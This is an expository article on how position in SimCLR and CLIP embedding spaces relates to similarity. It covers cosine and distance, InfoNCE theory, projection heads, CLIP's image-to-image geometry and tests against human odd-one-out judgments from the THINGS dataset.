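# Reading similarity from position in the embedding spaces of SimCLR and CLIP

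## SimCLR, CLIP and three ways to read a position

SimCLR and CLIP are methods for training a neural network, called an encoder, to turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Google researchers published SimCLR in 2020 and trained it on images alone. OpenAI published CLIP in 2021 and trained it on images with their captions. An embedding of two numbers would mark a point on a sheet of paper, and one of 2,048 numbers marks a point in a space nobody can draw, but the formulas for lengths and angles are the same in both.

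SimCLR and CLIP both use contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching inputs together and pushes others apart. Image search that returns the stored pictures nearest to a query is based on the assumption that inputs with nearby embeddings are similar. Whether that assumption holds, and what else might be inferred from position, depends first on what each model learned to match.

### Two training set-ups

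*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) starts from a batch of N unlabelled images and makes two altered copies of each, using a random crop stretched back to full size (sometimes flipped), a random colour distortion and a blur. The encoder, a standard image network called ResNet-50, turns each copy into 2,048 numbers, written h. A small extra network, the projection head, turns h into 128 numbers, written z, and training compares the z's. Each copy has one match and 2(N−1) non-matches, or 8,190 non-matches with the default batch of 4,096 images. The loss is a form of InfoNCE, which measures how well the true match stands out from the rest.

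Training uses no labels for what the pictures show, so photographs of two different dogs in the same batch count as non-matches, just as photographs of a dog and a truck do. If photographs of dogs still end up near one another, that is a by-product of the training and needs its own explanation.

The quality of the embeddings depends heavily on the choice of alterations. Crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, and Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms are enough to tell images apart, so a network could solve the matching task by colour alone. In their tests, no single alteration produced good embeddings, even when the network matched images almost perfectly. Success at matching therefore doesn't show what kind of similarity nearness in the trained space reflects.

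SimCLR discards the projection head after training. A linear classifier trained to name the object in an image is more than 10 percentage points more accurate on h than on z. To find out why, Chen and colleagues added further alterations to the training, then trained small networks to predict from h or z which alteration an image had undergone. The networks identified rotations by multiples of 90 degrees with 67.6% accuracy from h and 25.6% from z, where chance is 25%. They told noisy images from clean ones with 99.5% accuracy from h and 59.6% from z, where chance is 50%. "The SimCLR embedding" can therefore mean either h or z. The difference matters when reading similarity from position, because training acts on the angles between z's, while most people who use SimCLR take h.

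CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs they collected from the internet. A linear map on top of each encoder projects its output into a shared space, where CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1. A batch of N pairs gives an N × N table of similarities between images and texts. Training raises the N entries for true pairs and lowers the other N² − N, which number over a billion for a batch of 32,768.

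CLIP's training alters images only by cropping them, so nothing in it pushes the model to ignore colour. Every entry in the table compares an image with a text, never with another image, so two photographs can end up close together only indirectly, for instance because their captions are similar. Classification uses the same table. One embeds the sentence "A photo of a {label}." for each candidate label and chooses the label whose sentence is most similar to the picture. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

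### Measuring nearness

The similarity in both losses is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings drawn as arrows from the origin:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u·v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow u. The value is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the arrows' tips.

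Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per image and placed three images on a circle of radius 1, with a dog at 10 degrees, a cat at 30 and a truck at 100.

| Pair | Angle | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 20° | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| cat, truck | 70° | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| dog, truck | 90° | 0 | 1.41 |

The dog and the cat are the closest pair, so the truck is the odd one out. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) use cosines this way in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* to predict which of three objects a person will pick as the odd one out. Random guessing would be right one time in three.

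When two embeddings u and v have length 1, as CLIP's do, their squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(u, v), so cosine and distance always rank pairs by similarity in the same order. The rankings can differ for SimCLR's h, whose length varies. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine of 1 but lie nine units apart.

Shifting every point by the same amount also changes the cosines but not the distances. For example, adding 5 to the first coordinate of the dog, the cat and the truck changes the cosines to 0.998, 0.993 and 0.985. The truck is still the least similar to the other two, but even its cosines are now close to 1. A single cosine therefore means little without the cosines of other pairs in the same model.

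Sometimes only the ranking of distances matters. An image's k nearest neighbours are the k images whose embeddings lie closest to its own, and a test based on these neighbours ignores how much closer they are than the rest.

A similarity matrix describes a whole arrangement by recording the similarity of every pair of images in a table with one row and one column per image. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) explains the advantage of this for brain recordings, which also applies to networks. Two systems may have different numbers of units and no known match between their units, but their tables for the same images have the same rows and columns. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses such tables to compare systems. It records each system's responses to the same inputs, computes the dissimilarity of every pair of responses within each system, and correlates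 the two tables entry by entry. Researchers often correlate ranks because the dissimilarities can have the same order in both systems but different scales.

The other standard comparison is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to neural networks. Let X hold one model's embeddings, one image per row, and let Y hold the other model's embeddings of the same images. Shift every column to an average of zero. In its linear form,

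CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is a simpler way to picture it, which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) also gives: write each centred similarity matrix out as one long list and take the cosine between the two lists. The score runs from 0 to 1. RSA and CKA are close relatives, and according to *System identification of neural systems* (2023) linear CKA coincides under certain conditions with a statistically reweighted ("whitened") form of RSA.

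### Three claims about position

People who treat position as meaningful may have quite different claims in mind.

The distance claim is that the closer two embeddings lie, the more alike the inputs are, by some outside standard such as human judgment.

The displacement claim is that a given change, say from clean to dirty, shifts the embedding by the same vector, whatever the object. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, the vectors for different objects share a direction but may differ in length. The stronger version also requires the same length, so the embedding of a dirty carpet behaves like a sum of one term for "dirty" and another for "carpet".

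The rotation claim is that only relative positions carry meaning. Rotating the dog, the cat and the truck by 50 degrees, to 60, 80 and 150, leaves every cosine and distance in the table unchanged. The same holds in any number of dimensions for an orthogonal map, meaning a rotation or a reflection. CLIP's loss depends on the embeddings only through their cosines, so applying the same rotation to all the image and text embeddings doesn't change the loss. The same is true of rotating SimCLR's z. Neither loss, then, gives a reason to expect any single coordinate to stand for anything in particular, or to match the same coordinate in a second training run.

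SimCLR's h is harder to interpret because the loss alone does not determine even the distances in it. Kornblith and colleagues point out that when a fully connected layer follows, one can stretch or shear the embeddings by any invertible linear map and undo the change in that layer's weights, leaving the network's output the same. SimCLR's projection head begins with such a layer. Kornblith and colleagues still argue that distances deserve attention, because stretching the embeddings affects how gradient descent adjusts the weights, even when the output stays the same. Networks that start from different random weights also develop similar large-scale axes of variation, and hence similar distances.

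"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also proves that any similarity score unchanged by every invertible linear map gives the same result for all pairs of full-rank embeddings with at least as many coordinates as there are images. On 2,000 test images, such a score would therefore be the same for every pair of full-rank embeddings with 2,048 coordinates. CKA avoids this problem because it is unchanged only by rotation, reflection and uniform scaling.

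Distances can reflect similarity even when the same change moves different objects in different directions. Suppose a clean dog is at 10 degrees on the circle, a dirty dog at 20, a clean truck at 100 and a dirty truck at 110. The clean and dirty versions of each object are closest to each other, and the dogs are far from the trucks. Yet the arrow from clean dog to dirty dog is perpendicular to the arrow from clean truck to dirty truck.

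The dirty dog lies closer to the clean truck (80 degrees) than to the dirty one (90 degrees), so distance here reflects kind but not dirtiness. A stricter distance claim would require distances to reflect dirtiness as well, at least on average. Let u and v be the two clean-to-dirty arrows. If we add the squared distances for the two dog-truck pairs that differ in dirtiness, then subtract the same sum for the two pairs that agree, the result is always 2u·v. The stricter claim therefore requires u·v to be positive, which means the arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. This implies only that the displacements roughly agree in direction, since they could still differ by 45 degrees.

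The reverse failure is easier to build. Suppose dirt moves every image by (0, 10), and changing a dog to a truck moves it by (1, 0). The displacement claim holds perfectly. But the dirty dog is one unit from the dirty truck and ten from the clean dog, so its nearest neighbour is wrong for anyone sorting by kind of object.

Rotating a cloud of random points also preserves the distances between them, so the rotation claim doesn't support the other two. It doesn't follow from them either, because an engineer could reserve the first coordinate of an embedding for brightness and still make distances and displacements work as those two claims describe. Absolute position would then carry meaning too, and a rotation would mix brightness with the other coordinates without changing any similarity.

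### What a linear probe establishes

Much of the evidence that embeddings hold meaning comes from linear probes, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. The researcher freezes the encoder, takes embeddings x of labelled examples, and trains a set of weights w and an offset b so that the sign of w·x + b gives the class. Chen and colleagues evaluate SimCLR this way on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so the probe has one set of weights for each. A probe on h reached 69.3% accuracy with ResNet-50 and 76.5% with a network four times as wide, the same accuracy as a ResNet-50 trained on the labels.

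High accuracy shows that a flat boundary can separate the classes, but it does not establish the distance claim, because the probe's weights can magnify a coordinate that hardly affects distance. Suppose the first coordinate is 0.1 for animals and −0.1 for vehicles, while the second runs from −10 to 10 with the brightness of the background. A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies every image correctly, but the nearest neighbours of a dog on snow are images with similarly bright backgrounds, whether they show animals or vehicles.

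The displacement claim does not follow either. Suppose every clean thing has −1 as its first coordinate and every dirty thing has +1, and dirt moves a carpet by (2, 5) and a kitchen by (2, −5). The probe is again perfect, but the two displacements point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.72. Sonthalia and colleagues make the general point that separability does not guarantee a consistent direction. Kriegeskorte and Kievit illustrate how varied such arrangements can be with ten invented sets of points. Two classes are discriminable in eight of them, forming tight clusters in some and lying along parallel lines in one.

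In CLIP, a trained probe can find more than similarity alone shows. CLIP's caption-based classification uses the cosine between picture and sentence directly, and Radford and colleagues compared it with linear probes trained on labels. The probes scored 10 to 25 points higher on most datasets, and the cosines came within three points on only five. The sentences probably cause part of the shortfall, since the label "boxer" in a set of pet photographs could also name an athlete. The two scores have a correlation of 0.82 across datasets, so probe accuracy is a useful hint about similarity but not a substitute for measuring it.

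A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Excess Separability* (2026) restates the consensus that failure shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the layer the researcher probed.

### Why every score needs a baseline

Probes can succeed even on untrained embeddings. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies of language models in which a classifier recovers a significant amount of information even from random features. One remedy is the control task, introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher assigns arbitrary labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising them, and measures how much more accurate the probe is on the real labels. In that paper, one layer of a trained language model and a random baseline gave similar accuracy at tagging parts of speech. The trained layer scored higher only when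 the comparison included the control task.

Comparisons between similarity matrices also have a floor, which is the score expected when the two are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measure it by shuffling one model's images, so that a dog in one matrix may line up with a truck in the other, and recomputing the score. For CKA, the floor is above zero and grows roughly as the number of coordinates divided by the number of images. Two unrelated sets of 128-number embeddings that vary equally in all directions would score about 0.1 on 1,280 images. Real embeddings vary far more in some directions than in others, so *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ties the floor to the effective number of dimensions. For the overlap between two lists of k nearest neighbours among n images, the floor is k/(n − 1), regardless of the number of coordinates.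 With ten neighbours and 1,280 images, that is under 1%.

Shuffling removes any link between the two models, but it cannot show whether training created that link, because a network with random weights still preserves some of the structure in the pixels. Testing the effect of training requires an untrained copy of the encoder, and the copy's score depends on the protocol. In Mahner and colleagues' comparison of 162 vision models, which includes networks trained with the SimCLR and CLIP objectives, untrained networks and raw pixels both scored near the floor on a measure of how far models share the same dimensions of similarity. In several studies that used RSA to compare networks with brain recordings, however, untrained networks rivalled trained ones as models of visual cortex. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) traces such a result in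 V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to the choice to leave the average response to each image in the data. Both similarity tables then mostly reflect how strongly each image drives the system overall, and the untrained network's table does so even more. An untrained baseline is therefore informative only if it uses the same images and preprocessing as the trained model.

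## What the training objective implies about position

Comparing an encoder with an untrained copy measures what training adds to the arrangement of embeddings. Deriving which arrangement would minimise the loss is another way to study this. SimCLR and CLIP match different things, but both minimise a form of InfoNCE, so much of the same argument applies to them.

### InfoNCE term by term

Take one embedding u (the anchor), its true match v⁺ and M non-matches v₁ to v_M. The loss for this anchor is

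L = −log [ exp(cos(u, v⁺)/τ) / ( exp(cos(u, v⁺)/τ) + Σₖ exp(cos(u, vₖ)/τ) ) ]

The exponentials turn the cosines into positive numbers, and dividing by their total makes them add up to 1 over all the candidates. The fraction therefore works as the probability that the model gives to the true match among the M + 1 candidates. The loss is zero if that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. In SimCLR, every altered copy serves as the anchor once. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) writes CLIP's loss as the average of two such terms. One term uses each image as the anchor and the texts in the batch as candidates, and the other swaps these roles.

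The temperature τ sets how strongly a difference in cosine affects the probability given to the true match. Suppose the true match has a cosine of 0.30 with the anchor and a single non-match has 0.25. With τ = 1 the match gets a probability of 51%, and with τ = 0.01 it gets 99.3%. CLIP learns τ during training, and *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) puts the multiplier 1/τ in such models close to 100. A small τ is necessary because cosines must lie between −1 and 1. With τ = 1 and SimCLR's 8,190 non-matches, the true match would get less than 0.1% even if its cosine were 1 and every non-match's were −1.

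Temperature also determines how the push is distributed among non-matches. *Understanding InfoNCE* (Cheng, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives the gradient, in which the push against each non-match equals its current probability divided by τ, so the nearest non-matches get the strongest push. If two of them have cosines of 0.25 and 0.20 with the anchor, the push on the nearer one is 5% stronger at τ = 1 and 148 times stronger at τ = 0.01. In SimCLR, the nearest non-match to a photograph of a dog may well be a photograph of another dog, and then the loss pushes hardest against the closeness that the distance claim relies on.

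### Alignment and uniformity

Taking the logarithm splits the loss into two parts, −cos(u, v⁺)/τ and the log of the sum over all candidates. In *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020), Wang and Isola showed that as the number of non-matches grows, the first part becomes an alignment loss, which is low when matches lie close together. The second becomes a uniformity loss, which is low when the embeddings spread evenly over the unit sphere.

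A meaningless arrangement can do well on both alignment and uniformity. For example, the network could map both altered copies of each photograph to a single point, with the points spread evenly over the sphere and assigned to photographs at random. Alignment would be perfect and uniformity as good as it can be, but a photograph of a dog would have random neighbours. This works as long as no altered copy could have come from two different photographs and the network is flexible enough to produce any arrangement.

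Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, revise the picture of two opposing forces. For training on images alone, they assign each point on the sphere a value U, which is low where embeddings lie close to their matches. If U is held fixed, the best density of embeddings at each point is proportional to exp(−U/τ). At a low temperature τ, almost all the embeddings crowd into the region where U is low, and uniformity only spreads them out within that region. They are then no longer expected to cover the whole sphere evenly.

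Cai and colleagues prove that the optimal density is unique. But a density describes how many embeddings lie in each region, not which images they belong to, so images could still be assigned to positions at random. For training on images and texts, they find another term that rewards a difference between the two distributions. This term may help sustain CLIP's modality gap, the separation between its image and text embeddings.

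### The ideal score is a log of co-occurrence

Alignment and uniformity leave out the statistics of the data, which can tie one input to another. Let p(x, y) be how often image x and text y occur as a pair, and let p(x) and p(y) be how often each occurs at all. The ratio

r(x, y) = p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))

is how many times more often the two occur together than they would by chance. A ratio of 1 means that they are unrelated.

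Now imagine a guesser with image x and a shuffled list of texts, one of which is x's own while the rest are random draws. Text y turns up as x's own with probability p(y | x) and as a random draw with probability p(y). Dividing the first by the second gives r(x, y), so the best guess gives each text a probability proportional to its ratio. InfoNCE is exactly the cross-entropy for this task, as *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) also sets out, and cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Since the model's probabilities are proportional to exp(cos(x, y)/τ), the ideal is

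cos(x, y)/τ = log r(x, y) + constant

The constant could vary by image if CLIP were trained only to guess texts from images, and by text if it were trained only to guess images from texts. CLIP's loss includes both tasks, so the constant must be the same for all pairs. Uesaka and colleagues state the result in this form, calling log r by its usual name, pointwise mutual information.

Suppose a dataset has equally many images of dogs, cats and trucks. Half the dog images are captioned "dog" and half "animal", half the cat images are captioned "cat" and half "animal", and all the truck images are captioned "truck". Dog images captioned "dog" then make up 1/6 of all pairs. If images and captions were paired at random, they would make up 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18, so the ratio is 3. The caption "animal" is twice as common as "dog", so its ratio for dog images is 1/6 divided by 1/9, or 1.5.

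| Ratio r | "dog" | "cat" | "animal" | "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog image | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| cat image | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| truck image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The rows for dog and cat agree on "animal" and on "truck", while the rows for dog and truck agree only on "cat", which matches neither. If the scores follow the table, dog and cat images must have the same cosine with the text "animal", so one can't be far from that text unless the other is too. This resemblance comes from a caption that both kinds of image share, not from any direct comparison of dogs with cats. It would be absent if no captions used a word like "animal".

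No arrangement can match the ratios of 0 exactly, because the log of 0 is minus infinity and a cosine can't go below −1. In one example arrangement on a circle, the text "animal" is at 0 degrees, the dog image at 36, the text "dog" at 72, the cat image at −36, the text "cat" at −72, and the truck image and its text at 180. The dog image is 36 degrees from both of its captions. Their ratios differ by a factor of two, but at τ = 0.01 that requires a cosine gap of only 0.007, which is less than one degree here. The dog image is 108 degrees from the text "cat" and 144 from the text "truck", although both of those ratios are 0. The dog and cat images are 72 degrees apart, and each is 144 degrees from the truck image.

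For pairs that never occur together, the data set no target beyond "as far apart as possible", and the space available on the sphere determines how far that is. *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning* (Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier, 2026) studies this case for a relative of InfoNCE that treats all images with the same class label as matches. Because images from different classes never count as matches, cosines cannot bring the loss down to its theoretical minimum. In the best possible arrangement, every class shrinks to a point, and classes of equal size are equally far apart. Three equal classes of dogs, cats and trucks would sit 120 degrees from one another, so dogs would be no nearer to cats than to trucks. When the classes differ in size, the angle between two of them depends only on their sizes, so a distance can reflect how many images a class has and nothing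 about what they show.

Even without zeros, a trained model may not reach the ideal. Uesaka and colleagues note that training may stop at a poorer solution, and that cosines between embeddings with a limited number of dimensions can't reproduce every possible table of ratios. They also prove that if a model did reach the ideal, averaging the caption embeddings for each class would give the weights of a linear classifier close to the best classifier of any kind. This requires that the captions represent the classes well and otherwise depend little on the particular image. The result helps explain why linear probes and caption-based classification work, but it doesn't determine how far apart two images lie.

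SimCLR has no captions, so its ratio applies to pairs of altered copies. Cheng and colleagues compare how often one photograph yields both copies with how often the two would be paired by chance. In an artificial test with known frequencies, the model's probabilities were close to the predicted ones (0.00115 against 0.00122 in the entry that differed most). Two whole photographs of different dogs never come from the same source, so their ratio is 0. But a tight crop of brown fur could come from either photograph, so it has a positive ratio with both and links them, as the word "animal" links dogs to cats.

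It is uncertain how much of SimCLR's structure comes from such overlaps. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) cites earlier proofs that contrastive learning on a finite dataset can produce solutions useless for any later task unless something about the network rules them out. Part of the structure must therefore come from the network's own tendency to treat similar pictures similarly, which isn't in the loss.

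### When training recovers the factors behind an image

Under stronger assumptions, one can prove much more about position. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a few hidden factors produce each image, much as settings such as a lamp's position and an object's hue produce a picture in a rendering program. The factors form a vector s of length 1, and every direction of s is equally likely. An unknown process turns s into an image, and different values of s always give different images.

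The last assumption about the data is that the match of an image with factors s has factors s′ with probability proportional to exp(κ s·s′). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution on the sphere, which peaks at s, falls off equally in all directions, and is narrower for larger κ. The encoder must also be flexible enough to fit these probabilities, and training must reach the minimum of the loss with an unlimited number of non-matches.

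The proof then takes three steps. First, as the number of non-matches grows, the loss approaches the cross-entropy between the true distribution of matches and the model's distribution, where the model's distribution is proportional to exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ) for embeddings f(x) and f(x′). Second, the cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so f(x)·f(x′) must be proportional to s·s′. (The ideal score gives the same result, since log r is κ s·s′ plus a constant when all factors are equally common.) Third, Zimmermann and colleagues extend the Mazur–Ulam theorem, a classical result about distance-preserving maps, to show that a map of the sphere that preserves these products must be orthogonal, up to a change of scale.

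In this ideal world, all three claims about position hold. Distances between embeddings are proportional to distances between factors. An orthogonal map is linear, so the same difference in the factors always gives the same difference between embeddings. Training determines the arrangement up to a rotation or reflection, so two separately trained models would differ only by a rotation or reflection. But "alike" here means close in the factors, and people may weigh those factors quite differently.

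To test the theorem, Zimmermann and colleagues generated ten factors, passed them through a random network to produce observations, and trained an encoder on the observations. A linear regression from the embeddings explained 99.4% of the variance in the true factors, against 67.0% from the raw observations. The figure stayed between 98.1% and 99.9% when they broke the theorem's assumptions by using other distributions of factors or matches and, in some runs, no sphere. It fell sharply once the factors of all images were more tightly bunched than those of matches, because a match then looks no different from a non-match. Since a linear regression can also undo stretching, these high scores are better evidence for consistent displacements than for faithful distances.

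The choice of similarity measure leaves the embedding free to rotate. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, for factors inside a box, training with certain distances other than the Euclidean one recovers each factor in its own coordinate, up to order, sign and scale.

### What real alterations do to the factors

The theorem requires matches to differ equally in every factor. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) point out in *InfoNCE* that SimCLR's alterations change some factors more than others. A tight crop changes some factors drastically, a blur changes sharpness moderately, and neither changes the kind of object in the image. When they mapped altered handwritten digits back to the factors of a model that generates digits, the distribution of the matches' factors was not a single symmetrical hump, and in some cases it had two humps.

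The ideal score shows how much each factor should affect similarity. If the factors vary independently, log r is a sum with one term per factor. A factor that the alterations redraw completely at random contributes log 1, which is 0, so it should have no effect on similarity, while a factor that hardly changes between copies contributes a lot. SimCLR's z should therefore reflect similarity in the factors that cropping, colour distortion and blur preserve.

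Experiments with known factors show an even greater loss of information. Rusak and colleagues made five of ten factors vary more between matches than the other five. Ordinary InfoNCE recovered almost nothing about the more variable five, even though matches were still somewhat similar in them. In another test, where each factor had its own degree of variability, a linear map from the embeddings explained 77.4% of the variance in the factors.

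Rusak and colleagues then replaced the cosine with a squared distance that has a learned weight for each coordinate. They proved that this loss, AnInfoNCE, recovers the factors up to an orthogonal map within each group of factors that vary equally. It raised the earlier 77.4% to 99.7%. The true factors of photographs are unknown, so there they tested whether a linear probe could detect the alterations used in training, with chance at 50%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, average accuracy on five colour alterations rose from 57.7% to 80.5%, but accuracy at naming the object fell from 90.9% to 88.4%.

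So an embedding can preserve more about an image yet be worse at sorting images by kind. Rusak and colleagues trace this conflict to the alterations. On rendered scenes, the conflict disappeared when they made matches by changing the true factors directly, and also when they used only one type of alteration. Most single alterations, however, gave poor classification. The theorem's ideal of keeping every factor in proportion may be the wrong goal for someone who wants photographs of dogs to lie together, since SimCLR classifies objects well partly because it discards differences between dogs.

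Torralba and Weiss start from a property of photographs instead of assumed factors. In a large and varied collection, the statistics are the same everywhere in the frame, so neighbouring pixels on the left resemble each other as much as those on the right. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad and smooth to fine and busy, and the uniform statistics make the strengths of these waves nearly independent. They also replace InfoNCE with a loss that equals it, up to a constant, when the embeddings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the batch is infinitely large. Earlier work had found that contrastive embeddings are roughly Gaussian.

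For a simple set of alterations (shifts that wrap around the edges, changes of brightness and contrast, and an idealised blur), they derive a best embedding exactly. It measures the image's power at several wave frequencies and divides each measurement by the average power at that frequency. This division, called whitening, makes the embeddings vary equally in all directions. Two images then lie close together if they have similar amounts of coarse and fine pattern, whatever objects they contain.

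Many different embeddings achieve this optimum. Some are rotations of each other, as in the 2021 theorem, but others measure different sets of frequencies. These are not rotations of each other and can disagree about which images are neighbours. Torralba and Weiss conclude that there is no reason to expect such embeddings to be particularly useful for recognition. Harder alterations narrow the choice. When images are shifted and noise is added, the best embedding that their small network can compute favours middle frequencies, where the signal is strong enough to survive the noise but not strong enough to dominate. They call this partial whitening.

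Small networks with a single layer of filters learned the predicted wave patterns on photographs and even on artificial noise. Their embeddings also improved nearest-neighbour recognition of CIFAR-10 photographs, but whitening the pixels directly, with no contrastive training, gave comparable accuracy for most alterations. The exception was a set of stronger alterations close to those in current use, with random crop sizes and nonlinear colour changes, under which the networks learned localised filters that captured more than whitening did. This setting is also the closest to SimCLR, which uses a far deeper network, ResNet-50, so the theory explains a baseline level of visual similarity better than it explains why images of dogs lie near each other.

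### The projection head stands between the loss and SimCLR's embedding

All these results concern the vectors that the loss compares. In SimCLR these are the z's, but most studies measure the h's. Using probes, Chen and colleagues recovered much more information about an image's alterations from h than from z. Rusak and colleagues found the same for colour alterations on ImageNet. With ordinary InfoNCE, a linear probe detected them with an average accuracy of 74.4% before the projection head and 53.0% after it.

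Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, explains the effect through geometry. Suppose the head were a single matrix W, so that z = Wh. Leaving out the rescaling to length 1, the similarity of two images would be

z₁·z₂ = h₁ᵀ(WᵀW)h₂

The matrix WᵀW acts as a learned metric on the space of h that weights some directions heavily and others hardly at all. The encoder can therefore keep colour information in h while the head shrinks it before the loss is computed.

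Suppose h has two coordinates, one for shape and one for colour, with a red ball at (0, 3), a blue ball at (0, −3) and a red cube at (2, 3). In h, the red ball is 2 units from the red cube and 6 from the blue ball. If the projection head divides the colour coordinate by 10 to produce z, the red ball is still 2 units from the red cube but only 0.6 from the blue ball. Its nearest neighbour is therefore the red cube in h and the blue ball in z.

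SimCLR's actual head is nonlinear, so the way it measures distance can vary from place to place. Chaudhry shows that training for invariance makes the head shrink differences along the directions in which alterations move an image, until those differences vanish from z. Without a head, the encoder itself would lose these differences, and a model trained with colour distortions would struggle to tell cat breeds apart by their coats. The proofs rely on idealised assumptions, including that the head adapts much faster than the encoder.

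The head protects information in h, but its weights can also undo a stretching of h, so the theorems do not carry over to h. For example, when a head is present, the propositions in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) explicitly concern the layers of the head, not the encoder's output. Whether distances in h track similarity therefore has to be measured.

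### CLIP never compares two images

CLIP's loss acts directly on the embeddings in the shared space, but according to *IsoCLIP* (2026), its only image-to-image constraint is that each embedding has length 1, which doesn't relate different images to each other. Several studies infer that distances between images may be poorly calibrated, a problem they call intra-modal misalignment.

The geometric argument is easy to see on a circle with the text "cat" at 0 degrees. Images at 60 and −60 degrees both have a cosine of 0.5 with the text, yet they are 120 degrees apart. Two images at 60 degrees would also both have a cosine of 0.5 with it, but they would coincide. Two images' scores with "cat" therefore don't determine how close the images are to each other.

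Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that CLIP trains on far more than one text. A second text at 90 degrees has cosines of 0.87 and −0.87 with the two images. In d dimensions, d texts are enough to determine an image's embedding. If the rows of T are the text embeddings and the column s holds the image's cosines with them, the image's embedding is T⁻¹s. The image-to-text cosines therefore determine all the image-to-image cosines.

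The argument works only if none of the d texts is a weighted sum of the others, since otherwise T has no inverse. Herzog and Wang require only that the texts be distinct, which is not enough. Even when T has an inverse, if texts point in nearly the same direction, small errors in the image-to-text scores can become large errors in the similarity between images. For example, if the second text lay at 1 degree instead of 90, the two images would score 0.515 and 0.485 with it, a difference of only 0.03 for images 120 degrees apart.

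The argument proves that the distances between images are determined, but not that they match what anyone means by similarity. The profile of captions each image would attract determines these distances. Two photographs should lie close together if people would write the same things about them, and a visual difference that captions rarely mention should have little effect on the distance.

The experimental evidence is also in dispute. *Cross the Gap* (2025) adjusts an artificial word until its text embedding approximates the query image's embedding, then uses that text embedding to search for similar images. With CLIP, this method found images of the same class better than comparing image embeddings directly. The outcome was different for SLIP, a model that adds a SimCLR-type loss between altered copies of an image to CLIP's loss. *Cross the Gap* concludes that CLIP's distances between images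 reflect similarity less well because its loss lacks such a term.

Herzog and Wang offer another explanation, which is that reducing an image to one word discards its background and style and keeps its main subject, which the test's labels usually name. They repeated a test on photographs of cats and dogs in which CLIP had seemed to do badly, and added two DINO models, which learn from images alone. Scores are mean average precision, where 100 means that every image of the right class ranks ahead of all images from other classes.

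| Model | Text query, image results | Image query, image results |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3 | 87.1 |
| DINOv2 | – | 81.8 |
| DINOv3 | – | 84.3 |

CLIP's 87.1 is well below its 99.3, but both models trained to compare images with images did worse, so the lack of an image-to-image term can't be the whole reason for the low score. An image query is ambiguous in a way that the word "cat" is not, because a picture of a cat on a sofa may reasonably lie nearer to one of a dog on the same sofa than to one of a cat in the snow. A classifier on CLIP's image embeddings reached 99.7% when given 16 labelled examples of each class to indicate which difference mattered.

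## Tests against human judgments of similarity

The cat-and-dog test scored CLIP against labels, but a label records only one way two photographs can be alike. Testing the distance claim requires an outside standard that covers any pair of images, and the most direct way to get one is to ask people how similar the images are.

### The odd-one-out task

THINGS is a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Martin Hebart and colleagues showed people three of these photographs at a time, each of a different kind of object, and asked which was the most different from the other two. By 2020 they had 1.46 million answers from 5,301 online workers, and the total later grew to 4.7 million from 12,340 people. Picking one image of three avoids a problem with rating similarity on a scale, where two people may give different numbers to the same degree of similarity.

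Random guessing would match a person's choice 33.3% of the time. No method can match every choice, because people disagree. Most would pick the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but there is no obvious choice among a knife, a table and a candelabra. To measure the disagreement, Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets. They estimated that the best strategy, giving the most popular answer every time, would match 67.2% of individual answers. A score of 50% is about halfway between chance and the estimated maximum.

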